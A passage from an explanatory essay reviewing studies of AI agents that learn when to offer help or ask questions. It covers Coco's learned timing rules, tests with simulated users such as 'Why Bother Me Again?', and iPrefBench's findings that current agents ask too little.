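The score is 1 if the user accepts every offer and never has to request help, and 0 if the user accepts none. Coco would score 0.53 with a user who accepted five offers, rejected five and made four requests. The average score rose from 0.199 on the first day to 0.515 by the end of the week. Six of the ten people had a score of zero on the first day, and all six later received suggestions they found helpful.

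This evidence is useful because it comes from real people doing real work. But everyone used the version that learned, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning. The score would also rise if people stopped requesting help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that users may want help without requesting it.

The participants' records stayed private, so readers can inspect only the rules Coco learned on one author's computer. By the second day, Coco had learned that it was often good to offer help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, it offered help when the author was filling in a TODO and kept quiet when the author was scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it also kept quiet when the author was adding material that had already been verified.

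These rules describe when the author wants help, but not why. The author may add verified material by hand because accuracy matters a great deal to them, because they enjoy the work, or because an earlier tool did it badly. Coco can time its offers well without knowing the reason, but the reason would matter if Coco had to decide what to do with the author's old drafts.

Reactions do seem to be a good source of this narrower kind of knowledge. In a separate test with four invented users, Shao and colleagues compared versions of three models. One version of each model got a full description of what each user wanted, while others learned from examples of when that user would accept help. For all three models, the best version that learned from examples beat the one with the description. This is some evidence for the behavioural view, although another language model had decided when the invented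 users would accept help.

How much an owner wants to be asked is a preference, and it can differ between parts of her life. Ruth might let her agent reply to contractors unsupervised but want to approve every message to her family. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn such preferences from four simulated users over four months of invented work and home life. The users were based on characters from two television comedies. Agents using any of three memory systems that searched past exchanges did no better than agents with no memory. Agents using a fourth system, which kept notes in files, did better but applied preferences outside the context in which they had learned them.

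### Which view the results favour

The *iPrefBench* results are evidence against the strongest form of the behavioural view, that enough records make questions unnecessary. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the history raised its score on inferable details by 27 points but barely changed its score on ask-only details. Adding a questioning step raised the ask-only score by 36 points and the inferable score by four. An agent that relies only on records or only on questions will therefore fail many ordinary requests.

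However, the team built this division into the test, so the results can't show how many of a real person's missing details are of each kind. They also rest on one invented person with unusually tidy habits. Asking was easier than usual too, because the simulated Jordan always had an answer and never got tired of questions. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which draws on more than 500 hours of real computer use, gives another reason for caution, because models trained on the real records predicted when people wanted help substantially better than models trained on synthetic ones.

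The finding that agents ask too little is better supported, since three tests with different invented users and tasks all point to it. The view that the agent should ask is therefore right about what current agents most often fail to do. But an agent will only ask if it notices that something is missing. Most of the gaps in these tests, such as a missing date or number of guests, are easy to recognise once someone looks for them. Ruth's request about her newsletters has no such gap, so even the added questioning step might not lead an agent to ask about the bulletin.
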